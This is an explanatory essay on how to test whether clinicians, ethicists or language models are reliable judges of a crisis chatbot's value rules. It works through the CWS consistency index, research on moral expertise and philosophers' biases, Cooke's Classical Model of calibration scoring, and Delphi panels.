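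Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as recognition. A nurse on a ward for newborns sometimes senses that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it, because the baby resembles others who turned out to be infected. This works only under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, with stable relationships between signs that someone could in principle identify and later events or the results of possible actions. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. The nurse meets both conditions, but someone who forecasts political events decades ahead fails the first, however clever and experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is no guide to whether the conditions hold.

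Kahneman and Klein draw on a review by Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, which sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants did well. Psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and court judges did poorly, which seems to count against the clinic's panel. But physicians and nurses appeared on both lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results, which they call "fractionated expertise", are the rule. Psychotherapists, for example, get plenty of feedback on how a patient responds during a session but very little on their long-term predictions. In one large review they cite, simple formulas predicted some outcomes, including suicide attempts, clearly better than clinicians did. So the clinic's psychiatrists may know very well how to calm a frightened person and still be poor at predicting which users will attempt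 suicide.

Suppose a psychiatrist phones a patient's sister against the patient's wishes. If the patient survives, the call may have saved a life, or it may have been unnecessary. If the patient never comes back, the psychiatrist probably won't learn why. Feedback this poor can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who was about to develop typhoid. His predictions often came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients. A psychiatrist who phoned relatives at the slightest worry would see most patients survive, since most would have survived anyway, and could take each survival as proof of good judgment.

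If the clinic kept records on what happened to a thousand such patients, it might learn how many lives the calls saved and how many people stopped seeking help because of them. But it still would not learn how many people it is acceptable to drive away for each life saved, because that is a value judgment, and no later event shows whether someone got it right.

People do get some moral feedback. Patients thank their doctors or complain, colleagues object, and doctors regret things. A doctor who ignored all this would be a worse doctor. But this feedback mainly teaches doctors what patients and colleagues approve of, and a profession can approve of the wrong thing for a long time. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer.

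### Consistency and the CWS index

For fields with no known answers, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed looking only at the judgments themselves. As Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, explain, a good judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case seen twice. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines these requirements in a ratio:

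CWS = discrimination / inconsistency = (mean square between cases) / (mean square within repeats).

A mean square is a standard measure of spread. Suppose two psychiatrists rate the danger in three messages from 0 to 10, and a week later see the same messages again without being told they are repeats.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Between cases | Within repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
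| Judge A | 2, 2 | 5, 4 | 8, 9 | 21.5 | 0.33 | 64.5 |
| Judge B | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 6, 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Judge A's average ratings for the three messages are 2, 4.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5. The squared distances from 5 are 9, 0.25 and 12.25, which add up to 21.5. Doubling this, because there are two ratings per message, gives 43, and dividing by the number of messages minus one gives 21.5. The two ratings of message 1 are identical, so they contribute 0 to the variation between repeats. The two ratings of message 2 each lie half a point from their average, which contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and message 3 contributes the same. The total of 1, divided by the three repeated messages, is 1/3. The index is 21.5 divided by 1/3, or 64.5.

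Judges A and B are equally inconsistent. Their scores differ only because B rates every message about the same. B could become perfectly consistent by answering 6 every time, but B's discrimination would then fall to zero.

With so few cases, the index is very unstable. If judge A had given message 3 two 8s, the score would have been 109. The index also adds less new information than its name might suggest. It measures reliability in the sense already described, but compares one judge's ratings on two occasions instead of the ratings of two judges. When each case has two ratings, (CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1) is a form of the ICC, and for judge A it is 0.97.

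Weiss and colleagues tested how well the index tracks skill, using two tasks that have right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. Ranking people by CWS agreed moderately with ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. Ranking them by closeness to the group's average answer agreed more closely, at 0.70 and 0.89. As with the holidays, though, this is to be expected when everyone is aiming at the same target.

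Weiss and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, because a judge can be discriminating and consistent about the wrong thing. Someone who rated chatbot replies purely by length would get an excellent score, because long replies would reliably get high marks and short ones low marks. The index would be the same whether or not length mattered.

Evidence from aviation casts doubt even on the claim that experts must score highly. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk of flights in various weather conditions. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. The pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. One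 possible reason is that a novice who looks at a single feature, such as cloud height, can repeat a rating more easily than a pilot who weighs several.

Memory may have helped too, because someone who remembers answering 70 can answer 70 again. Pauley and colleagues therefore gave a second group of pilots another task between scenarios to make remembering harder, and more experienced pilots then scored higher. In an earlier study for her doctoral thesis, *Personal risk management in pilots* (2007), Pauley had also found that pilots outscored non-pilots. So the index can detect expertise when the procedure is right. But the thesis includes a harder test, in which 32 pilots flew a simulator into bad weather. Eighteen turned away, 12 carried on past the point where they should have decided, and two crashed. Their scores on the improved version of the index were unrelated to what they did, although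 a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed with so few pilots. Still, a clinic that chose its panel by CWS would be relying on a measure that did not predict behaviour in the situation it was meant for.

The index is even less suitable for comparing a panel with a language model. A model with the randomness in its output turned off will usually give the same message the same rating every time. Its inconsistency is then zero or close to it, so its CWS is very large or undefined, even if its ratings are poor. Rewording each message slightly before showing it again would be a fairer test. A model could fail it, since Oh and Demberg found that a change as trivial as relabelling the options can alter a model's moral verdict.

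### The argument over moral expertise

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can be an expert on values. Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that someone can in a short article of 1972, *Moral Experts*. At the time, many philosophers thought their job was to analyse moral language and that they had no special competence to advise anyone. Singer's reply runs roughly like this:

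1. Reaching a sound moral conclusion takes relevant facts, clear concepts, valid reasoning and time to think.
2. Moral philosophers have training in the concepts and the reasoning, and their job gives them time to gather the facts and think about them.
3. So moral philosophers will, other things being equal, reach sound moral conclusions more often than other people.

One can reject the first premise by denying that there are sound moral conclusions to reach. The clinic would then have nothing to check, since neither draft could be better guidance than the other. Most sceptics about moral expertise don't go so far. David Archard, in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), rejects several popular objections to such expertise, including that ethics lacks objectivity, that moral philosophers disagree too much, and that nobody could tell who the experts are.

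Archard's own objection is that philosophers have no special source of moral knowledge, because they test their theories against common-sense morality, and everyone has command of its precepts. These are the basic precepts ordinary people already live by. For example, if a moral theory implies that it is fine to torture one person to entertain a crowd, most philosophers take that as a reason to give up the theory.

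This does not quite follow, because philosophers could start from the same precepts as everyone else and still be better at working out what those precepts imply for a difficult case. Similarly, nearly everyone can add, but some people are much better than others at keeping a company's accounts. Archard concedes that philosophers may have a limited expertise of this sort, because only they develop the precepts into a full set of judgments. The concession is important here because a value specification needs something like that set. But Archard thinks that even then people should not defer to philosophers, for reasons of autonomy and democracy. Those reasons bear on who has the right to write the clinic's rules more than on whose rules would be best.

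Singer's second premise is partly an empirical claim, since training helps only if it improves moral judgment. Psychologists can test whether irrelevant factors change philosophers' verdicts, even though they can't test whether those verdicts are correct. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they repeated the experiment under conditions that gave philosophers a better chance of resisting this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

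Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In the version called Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker in front of the boxcar. A third version, Drop, replaces the shove with a lever that opens a trapdoor under the victim. Among people who saw Push and Switch, 24% rated them the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. Philosophers were no less affected by the order than the others. Among professors specialising in ethics, who saw Switch with either Push or Drop, 26% rated the two cases the same in one order and 56% in the other. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, although the difference between the two groups' shifts could be due to chance.

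Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a plan that would save a fixed number of people for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% did when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Some have suggested that people hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the switch reasonable. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this would not explain why participants' second answers moved towards the choice favoured by the first wording they had seen.

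Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They took about twice as long as the other half, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on these problems or that they already had stable opinions about them.

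A specification consists mostly of principles, and the evidence on those is more mixed. After the cases, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after one order of cases and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Responses to another principle were less steady, with 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop saying that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

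Defenders of philosophical expertise have often compared philosophers with mathematicians. Rini reports in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that they argue nobody distrusts a trained mathematician's intuitions just because untrained people have poor ones. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) note that this defence succeeds only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. They found that philosophers and other people were both affected by whether a question described the reader or someone else as acting, to about the same degree but in opposite directions. This difference doesn't show that philosophers' intuitions are better. The comparison with mathematicians is also weak by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because a mathematician who has a false hunch can find the error in the proof.

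More recent evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a large online study of several well-known biases. Expert ethicists showed some of these biases but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann call the question of intuitive expertise in moral philosophy "anything but settled".

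None of this refutes Singer. His expert gathers information and thinks at length, whereas participants who weren't told to reflect typically spent under a minute on each trolley case. The comparison group in 2015 were highly educated academics, so the study can't show that philosophers do no better than the general public. And two groups could be equally easy to sway while one of them was right more often. But Singer's conclusion needs positive evidence that training improves moral verdicts, and these experiments provide very little. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority thought that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagreed about what it consists of. Their belief adds little support, since Burgman and colleagues' experts also had great faith in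 training and experience.

### What a panel can claim to know

Splitting a rule into its parts makes it easier to say what clinicians and ethicists know. For example, the psychiatrists' rule is that the bot should ask whether a user who mentions self-harm is in danger now, and give out the crisis number only if so. This rule depends on facts, such as how many people who answer "no" are in danger anyway. It also depends on practical skill, because a badly worded question may make a frightened person stop typing. And it contains a value judgment about how many missed emergencies are acceptable to avoid driving away users who just want to talk.

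Psychiatrists have a good claim to expertise on the facts, provided that they know the research or do well on seed questions. Years of practice are not enough, since clinicians predict suicide attempts poorly. They have a better claim to expertise on how to word the question, since they have asked it many times and seen immediately how people react. They also know better than most people what a missed emergency is like and what it does to a family, and anyone setting the acceptable number of missed emergencies should hear this from them. But two psychiatrists who agreed on every fact could still choose different numbers without either making a clinical mistake. Psychiatrists can also report what their profession's code requires, but the code itself may be wrong.

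Ethicists are trained to notice what a rule commits its author to. They have no special expertise on the facts, and usually little practical expertise unless they have worked in hospitals. Suppose a draft tells the bot to respect users' wishes about contacting their families, and also to do whatever is necessary to prevent a death. An ethicist should see quickly that these instructions conflict when a user who has taken an overdose asks the bot to tell nobody, and should know the main arguments on each side. Someone could test this skill by planting contradictions in a draft and counting how many the ethicist finds. It is much harder to test whether the ethicist is right about which instruction should give way.

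A comparison between the two drafts should therefore use the psychiatrists as a standard on matters of fact and practice, but not on value judgments. If following the model's draft would miss fewer emergencies but annoy more users, and the psychiatrists disagree with that tradeoff, their disagreement is a reason to ask both sides for their arguments. Before relying on the panel even for facts and practice, the clinic could test its consistency, without needing to know the right answers, by showing its members the test messages in different orders and repeating a few in slightly different words. A panel whose verdicts changed with the order would be a poor standard on any question.

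## Calibration: scoring experts on questions with known answers

The clinic can test whether its psychiatrists know the facts behind their rules. The best-developed test is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, introduced in the late 1980s. Experts first answer seed questions, which have known answers, and those who do well get more weight on the questions of interest. Doing well mainly means being well calibrated, so that things an expert calls 90% likely happen about nine times in ten, and not just guessing close to the truth.

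### From ten answers to a weight

An expert answers each seed question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Suppose the clinic asks what percentage of people treated for self-harm at a local hospital returned within a year, a figure the hospital has recorded but not published. One psychiatrist answers 10, 20 and 40. This psychiatrist sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10%, an even chance that it is below 20%, and a 5% chance that it is above 40%. Real seed questions are similar. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where 48 experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

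The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. The calibration score shows how well the actual shares fit this pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, writes the test statistic as

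T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k),

where N is the number of seed questions, s_k is the share of true values that fell in bin k, and p_k is the share expected there. The sum is the relative information between the two sets of shares. It is zero when they match exactly and grows as they move apart. Suppose the psychiatrist answers ten seed questions with these results:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th |
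|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| True values, out of ten | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Observed share | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| s ln(s / p) | 0.538 | −0.162 | −0.122 | 0.277 |

The last row adds up to 0.531, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives a T of about 10.6. If an expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which here is about 0.014. The psychiatrist's ranges contained only five of the ten true values when they should have contained nine, so they were much too narrow.

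The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for true values that fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins. But an expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, five on either side of the median, still gets 0.55. With so few questions, someone could therefore do quite well by giving absurdly wide ranges. The Classical Model discourages this with a second score, for information:

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k).

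Here r_k is the fraction of the overall range that bin k takes up. The overall range runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' numbers and the true value, extended at each end by 10% of the distance between them. If the lowest and highest are 5% and 55% for the hospital question, the range is 0% to 60%, and the answer 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.43. A colleague who answers 15, 20 and 30 scores 1.01. Narrow answers score higher whether or not they contain the truth. An expert's information score is the average of these scores over all the seed questions.

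The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, as long as the calibration score C reaches a cut-off α:

w ∝ C × I if C ≥ α, and otherwise 0.

Suppose one psychiatrist has a calibration score of 0.014 and an information score of 1.01, and another has 0.83 and 0.43. The products are 0.014 and 0.357, so the second psychiatrist gets 96% of the weight despite being much less informative. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores can differ ten-thousandfold within a panel, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted panel the best score on the seed questions when it is scored as a single expert. The panel's answer to any other question is then the weighted average of its members' distributions.

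### The record

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. The subjects include volcanoes, antibiotic resistance, invasive carp and the effect of Brexit on food prices. About three quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05, and a well-calibrated expert would get a score that low only one time in twenty. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, a working paper on a slightly smaller version of the data, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that 133 of 516 experts met the 0.05 threshold. Most panels had at least one or two such experts.

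So a typical expert's "90% sure" deserves little trust until someone has checked it. A panel that misjudges how much it knows is a poor reference standard for a machine, even on matters of fact.

Weighting experts by their scores doesn't obviously give better answers than weighting them equally. The weights will naturally look good on the questions used to set them, and the answers to the questions a panel was convened for usually stay unknown for years. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights on 80% of a study's seed questions, whose answers are known, and test the weighted panel on the rest. With ten seed questions there are 45 ways to hold back two, and they average over all of them. By the product of calibration and information, the performance-weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least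 42 wins would be about two in ten million.

These wins came from information, as the performance-weighted panels gave considerably narrower ranges. Their calibration was a little worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-back questions, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. That is often a good trade, but someone worried mainly about the true value falling outside the range might prefer equal weights.

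Performance weights also bring the panel's best guess closer to the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that simply averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.65 times as large, which means that performance weights reduced error by 39%, not the 65% they report. The simple average's errors were also 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights, which requires no scoring. Performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%, and this was on the same questions used to set the weights.

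How much performance weights help depends mostly on whether the panel includes a good expert. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted panel's combined score on held-back questions was typically 2.1 times that of the equally weighted panel, compared with 1.2 times elsewhere. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes a study of surgical procedures in which performance weights did worse than equal weights, regardless of how many seed questions were used to set the weights. The best expert on that panel had a calibration score of only 0.03.

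### Are some experts really better, or just luckier?

With ten questions each, some experts will do better than others by chance. To test whether chance alone could explain the differences, Cooke and colleagues shuffle answers within a panel. With 15 experts and ten seed questions, for example, a computer distributes the 15 answers to each question at random among 15 imaginary experts, one each, so every imaginary expert has a complete set of answers from a mixture of real people. The computer scores this imaginary panel, then repeats the procedure 1,000 times.

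If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one. If a few were consistently good, shuffling would scatter their good answers among everyone else's bad ones, and the high scores would mostly disappear. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by luck alone.

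This is strong evidence against the implicit assumption behind equal weighting, that all the experts in a panel are equally good. Cooke and colleagues suggest that luck might still be the whole explanation in about a fifth of the studies. That figure is rough, because they get it by adding up p-values, and a p-value is not the probability that luck was responsible. The test also can't separate lasting skill from a bad day. If a psychiatrist came to the session exhausted and did badly on every question, the shuffling would show a real difference from the other experts. Finding out whether that difference lasts would take a second session.

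### Criticisms of the scores and weights

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen raised two doubts that still shape the debate: whether the weights give experts an incentive to report their honest beliefs on each question, and whether the method works beyond the questions used to set it up.

The worry about incentives has some basis, because the method can reward a miss. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values can score 0.55, but would have scored 0.68 if one of those values had fallen just outside its range. Colson and Cooke answer that, with a suitable cut-off, honesty is the best policy over a long run of questions. They also point out a flaw in the obvious alternative of scoring each answer separately and adding up the results. Someone who always gives a coin a 50% chance of heads would get the same total whether it landed heads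 50 times out of 100 or every time. Ten questions are too few to count as a long run, but in practice experts can't easily exploit the Classical Model because they don't know the answers.

To test performance beyond the seeds, Clemen took 14 studies, left out one seed at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the omitted answer. Performance weights did better in nine studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight and together put the chance at 50%. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pair gives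 tails only a 32% chance, although the omitted toss was a tail. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because its example starts from a perfectly balanced record. Averaged over all the records a fair coin could produce, leaving out one toss accurately estimates how weights based on so few tosses would perform on a new toss. If a single toss can shift the weights fourfold, that is a weakness in the weights as well as a problem for the test. The larger count of 42 wins in 49 studies is a better answer to Clemen. Cooke developed the method and is an author of that count, but the data are public.

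Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that performance weights can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 to set the weights, and eight of the experts received some weight in at least one of them. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the test supports performance weighting as a method but does not validate any particular set of weights. Cooke (2008), replying to Clemen, says that analysts routinely remove seeds and experts one at a time to see how much the result changes. These checks can detect instability but don't remove it, so a clinic with ten seeds should be slow to conclude that one of its psychiatrists deserves all the weight.

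More seeds would help only if they added new evidence. Calleo points out that seeds often share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. An unexpected worldwide surge would have put all eight true values above the experts' ranges, so even a well-calibrated expert would have seemed badly wrong eight times because of one event. In Calleo's simulations, this kind of dependence made the standard test reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%.

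The simplest correction divides T by a "design effect", the number of seeds divided by the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. In three studies where Calleo could estimate this, 21, 18 and 20 seeds carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. A design effect of 1.5 would reduce the first psychiatrist's T from 10.6 to 7.1 and raise the calibration score from 0.014 to 0.07, which is a pass. The clinic could easily choose seeds that aren't independent, for instance by asking about readmissions at ten hospitals in the same year.

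Calleo also recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies. On the standard test, 75% of the scores were below 0.05. With an assumed design effect of 1.5, the share was 61%, and with 2 it was 53%. So overlapping questions may explain some of the experts' poor record, but probably not all of it.

In Calleo's simulations, weights based on the fairer, corrected scores predicted new quantities about as well as the standard weights, or slightly worse. This is because the standard scores penalise every expert too heavily but still penalise the worst experts most. Whether the weights used a cut-off mattered more. Performance weights without one had 13% to 19% less error than equal weights, while those with an optimised cut-off did little better than equal weights. The simulations used eight invented experts, so they don't overturn the results from real panels, but they do suggest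 that a clinic with few seeds should divide the weight among several experts instead of giving it all to one.

### Giving the same test to a language model

These formulas can also score language models. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked language models for probability distributions of December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, then compared the answers with weather records. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses seed questions to weight several models, and reports that Cooke-style weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile once unreliable ones were added. Similarly, in the human studies, scoring helps most when the experts on a panel vary in quality.

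*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is the fullest attempt to treat a model as an expert panel. Lorenz and Fritz give one language model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the same evidence and writes an estimate with reasons. The model then acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and reasons without saying whose they were, and the personas revise their answers. The study mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

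The researchers wanted to estimate risks that nobody can observe directly, so they first tested the method on similar quantities with known values. These were AI agents' success rates at hacking tasks, taken from three benchmarks. The personas' task was very close to answering seed questions. They saw the success rates of all the agents but one, with descriptions, and estimated the missing rate in a single round without discussion. For the benchmark that breaks results down by type of task, they estimated one missing cell of the table.

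| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates | Average error, in percentage points | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks from the models, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the remaining agents would be expected to produce negative values, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average. Most of the improvement came from learning which agent was which, so the estimates depended heavily on what the models already knew about other AI systems.

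This is good evidence that the models' best guesses were accurate, but not that their uncertainty estimates were. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. If these were meant as 90% ranges, the personas were overconfident, much like most of Cooke's experts. But Lorenz and Fritz did not ask for 90% ranges here, and they warn against reading them that way. They do report good calibration in another sense, because when tasks were grouped by predicted success rate, the actual rates were close to the predicted ones, but a model can pass this test while giving ranges that are far too narrow.

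Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to succeed in developing malware. The panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel and Opus 4.1 within 12.8 points of the same panel. In another, on ransomware, the models agreed well with the human medians on probabilities but less well on counts, such as the number of attackers.

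In the ransomware study, unclear wording also led the models to estimate far lower ransom payments than the humans did. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average, and the models' written reasoning showed that most of the personas had multiplied the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz made clear that they wanted the amount from victims who pay, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Without the written reasoning, the gap would have looked like a disagreement about the facts between the experts and the models.

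In the third study, an earlier one on ice sheets, 22 experts had used Cooke's method. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. Nobody knows yet which estimate is closer. The study was published before the models' training ended, so they may have seen its results, though evidently they didn't just repeat them.

A clinic could also give its psychiatrists and a model the same seed questions, ask both for the same three percentiles, and score both sets of answers. Because a model doesn't tire, it can answer several hundred questions, so its score need not rest on ten. But its training data may contain the answers, so the clinic would need to base the questions on unpublished records or on figures that appeared after the model's training.

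Five personas on one model should count as roughly one expert. In the ransomware study, personas sharing a model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after it, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after.

### What would a seed question for a value look like?

Cooke and colleagues recommend thinking of expert judgment as a way to get results from experiments that are possible in principle but not in practice. For example, the ice sheets can be measured in 2300, but nobody can wait that long. All 49 of their studies concern measurable quantities. No experiment could measure how much risk justifies breaking a confidence, so anyone who wants to score experts on values needs a substitute for measured answers. There are three plausible substitutes.

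The most straightforward approach is to base the questions on a guideline's factual premises. The psychiatrists' rule depends on the premise that most people in danger will say so when asked, and the model's rule on the premise that giving out the crisis number every time rarely drives people away. The clinic could turn each premise into questions about its own records and score both the psychiatrists and the model on their answers. Bad scores would be a good reason to distrust a draft, since a rule based on a false premise can do harm whatever its author's values.

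Experts with perfect calibration scores could still disagree about which rule to use. Suppose they all correctly estimate that, per 1,000 users who mention self-harm, asking first misses two more emergencies but keeps 60 more people talking, or 30 for each additional emergency missed. An expert willing to lose 50 users to catch one more emergency should prefer the model's rule, while one willing to lose only ten should prefer the psychiatrists' rule of asking first.

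Carrying weights from factual seed questions over to value judgments would therefore be a mistake. It would let the psychiatrist who best predicted hospital readmissions decide when the bot may break a confidence. Skill doesn't transfer reliably even between kinds of fact. An early study of the Classical Model found that experts' scores on almanac questions didn't predict their scores in their own field, so seed questions have to come from the field being assessed.

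**Predictions of what people will endorse** come closer to values. Before surveying its patients, the clinic could ask what percentage will agree that the bot should never contact relatives without permission. The survey result then serves as the true value, and the formulas apply unchanged. Huang and colleagues' public consultation, which collected votes on 275 statements, could supply many such questions, provided whoever answers them hasn't seen the results. Calleo's warning applies here too, because if the sampled patients are unusually protective of their privacy, the survey results for every privacy question will be off in the same direction.

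Scoring experts on how well they predict patients' answers is almost exactly the right way to test whether they can judge if a set of rules describes what patients value, but it tests the wrong skill for judging whether the rules are good guidance. An experienced pollster might beat every ethicist at it. A forecaster in 1960 could have scored well by predicting that American doctors would be reluctant to tell patients they had cancer, whether or not the forecaster approved. The clinic could improve the questions by asking what patients will endorse after hearing the arguments and the relevant facts. The experts would then at least be predicting considered judgments, though these can still be wrong.

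The remaining option is to use **settled cases**, where practically everyone who has thought about the matter agrees. For example, a bot should not tell a suicidal user which dose would be lethal, and a doctor should not enrol patients in an experiment without their knowledge. Experts could state their confidence in each verdict, and the clinic could check whether verdicts given with 90% confidence were right nine times in ten. Unlike the other two options, this one scores moral verdicts themselves.

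But settled cases are easy, so nearly everyone would pass and the scores would hardly distinguish one expert from another. Harder cases would distinguish them better, but they are usually hard because nobody has settled them. Psychiatrists also learn the answers to settled cases in training, and a language model will have read them many times. The clinic could avoid this by using a hospital ethics committee's confidential decisions, but it would then be testing who can predict that committee. Somebody also has to decide which cases count as settled, and if the panel's own profession decides, the answer key will include any mistake its members share.

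Settled cases work better as a minimum requirement than as a source of weights. Lorenz and Fritz take a similar approach to risks that nobody can observe, using tests that any reliable method must pass, though passing doesn't prove a method right. A draft that let the bot name a lethal dose would fail this requirement. The clinic's two drafts would probably both pass, since no settled case covers whether the bot should ask about danger before it gives out the number.

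## Combining several experts into one standard

Even if the clinic's psychiatrists passed every test of fact, they would still answer many questions differently, so someone would have to combine their answers into one standard before comparing it with a model's draft. The organisers can use a formula, such as an average or a vote, or the experts can discuss each question until they agree. The same opinions can lead to quite different standards, depending on the method.

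### What the experts do in each round

In a Delphi study, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the organisers count or average the final answers. Anonymity guards against dominant voices, groupthink and deference to rank, which the review *Expert opinion in decision-making* describes as well-documented risks of face-to-face panels.

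Another Delphi round may change few answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) includes a Delphi on educational values. By the second round, the experts had agreed on 29 of 48 items, but on none of the four about emotions. The organisers added concrete examples for the third round, but only two more items reached consensus, and 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same. For those two items, the examples may have clarified the wording without changing anyone's values.

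In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1980s, experts judge particular cases. As *ESSKA consensus initiative* describes it, a core team reviews the evidence and lists clinical scenarios for different kinds of patient. Panellists rate each one privately, meet to discuss the results, and then rate them all again. In *A multidisciplinary Delphi consensus to define evidence-based quality indicators*, for example, panellists rated 42 proposed measures of diabetic foot care from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate) and had a booklet of evidence to consult.

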